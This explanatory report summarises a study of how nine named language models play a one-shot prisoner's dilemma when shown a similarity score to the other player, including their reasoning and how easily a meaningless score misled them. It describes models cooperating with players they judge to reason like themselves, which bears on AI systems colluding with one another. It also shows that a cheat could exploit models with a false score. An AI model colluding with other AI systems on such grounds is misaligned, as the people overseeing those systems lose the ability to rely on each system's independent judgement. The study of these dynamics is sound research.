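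Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after seeing a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at the highest scores.

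Most of the models explained their cooperation as self-interest. Some treated the score as the probability, *b*, that the other player would make the same choice. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defector and 0 for mutual defection, defecting would then earn 2(1 − *b*) on average, and cooperating would be better if *b* is above 50%. Game theorists dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Models that viewed the other player as a separate decision-maker defected even when the score was 100%.

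Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model. If so, a model might cooperate with a different model that seemed to reason as it did, and defect against a copy of itself that didn't.

The models were also easy to mislead. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 discounted it, and at a score of 100% one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the meaningless score as a reason to cooperate. A cheat unlike either of these two models who could show one of them a high score would get 2 each time that model cooperated.
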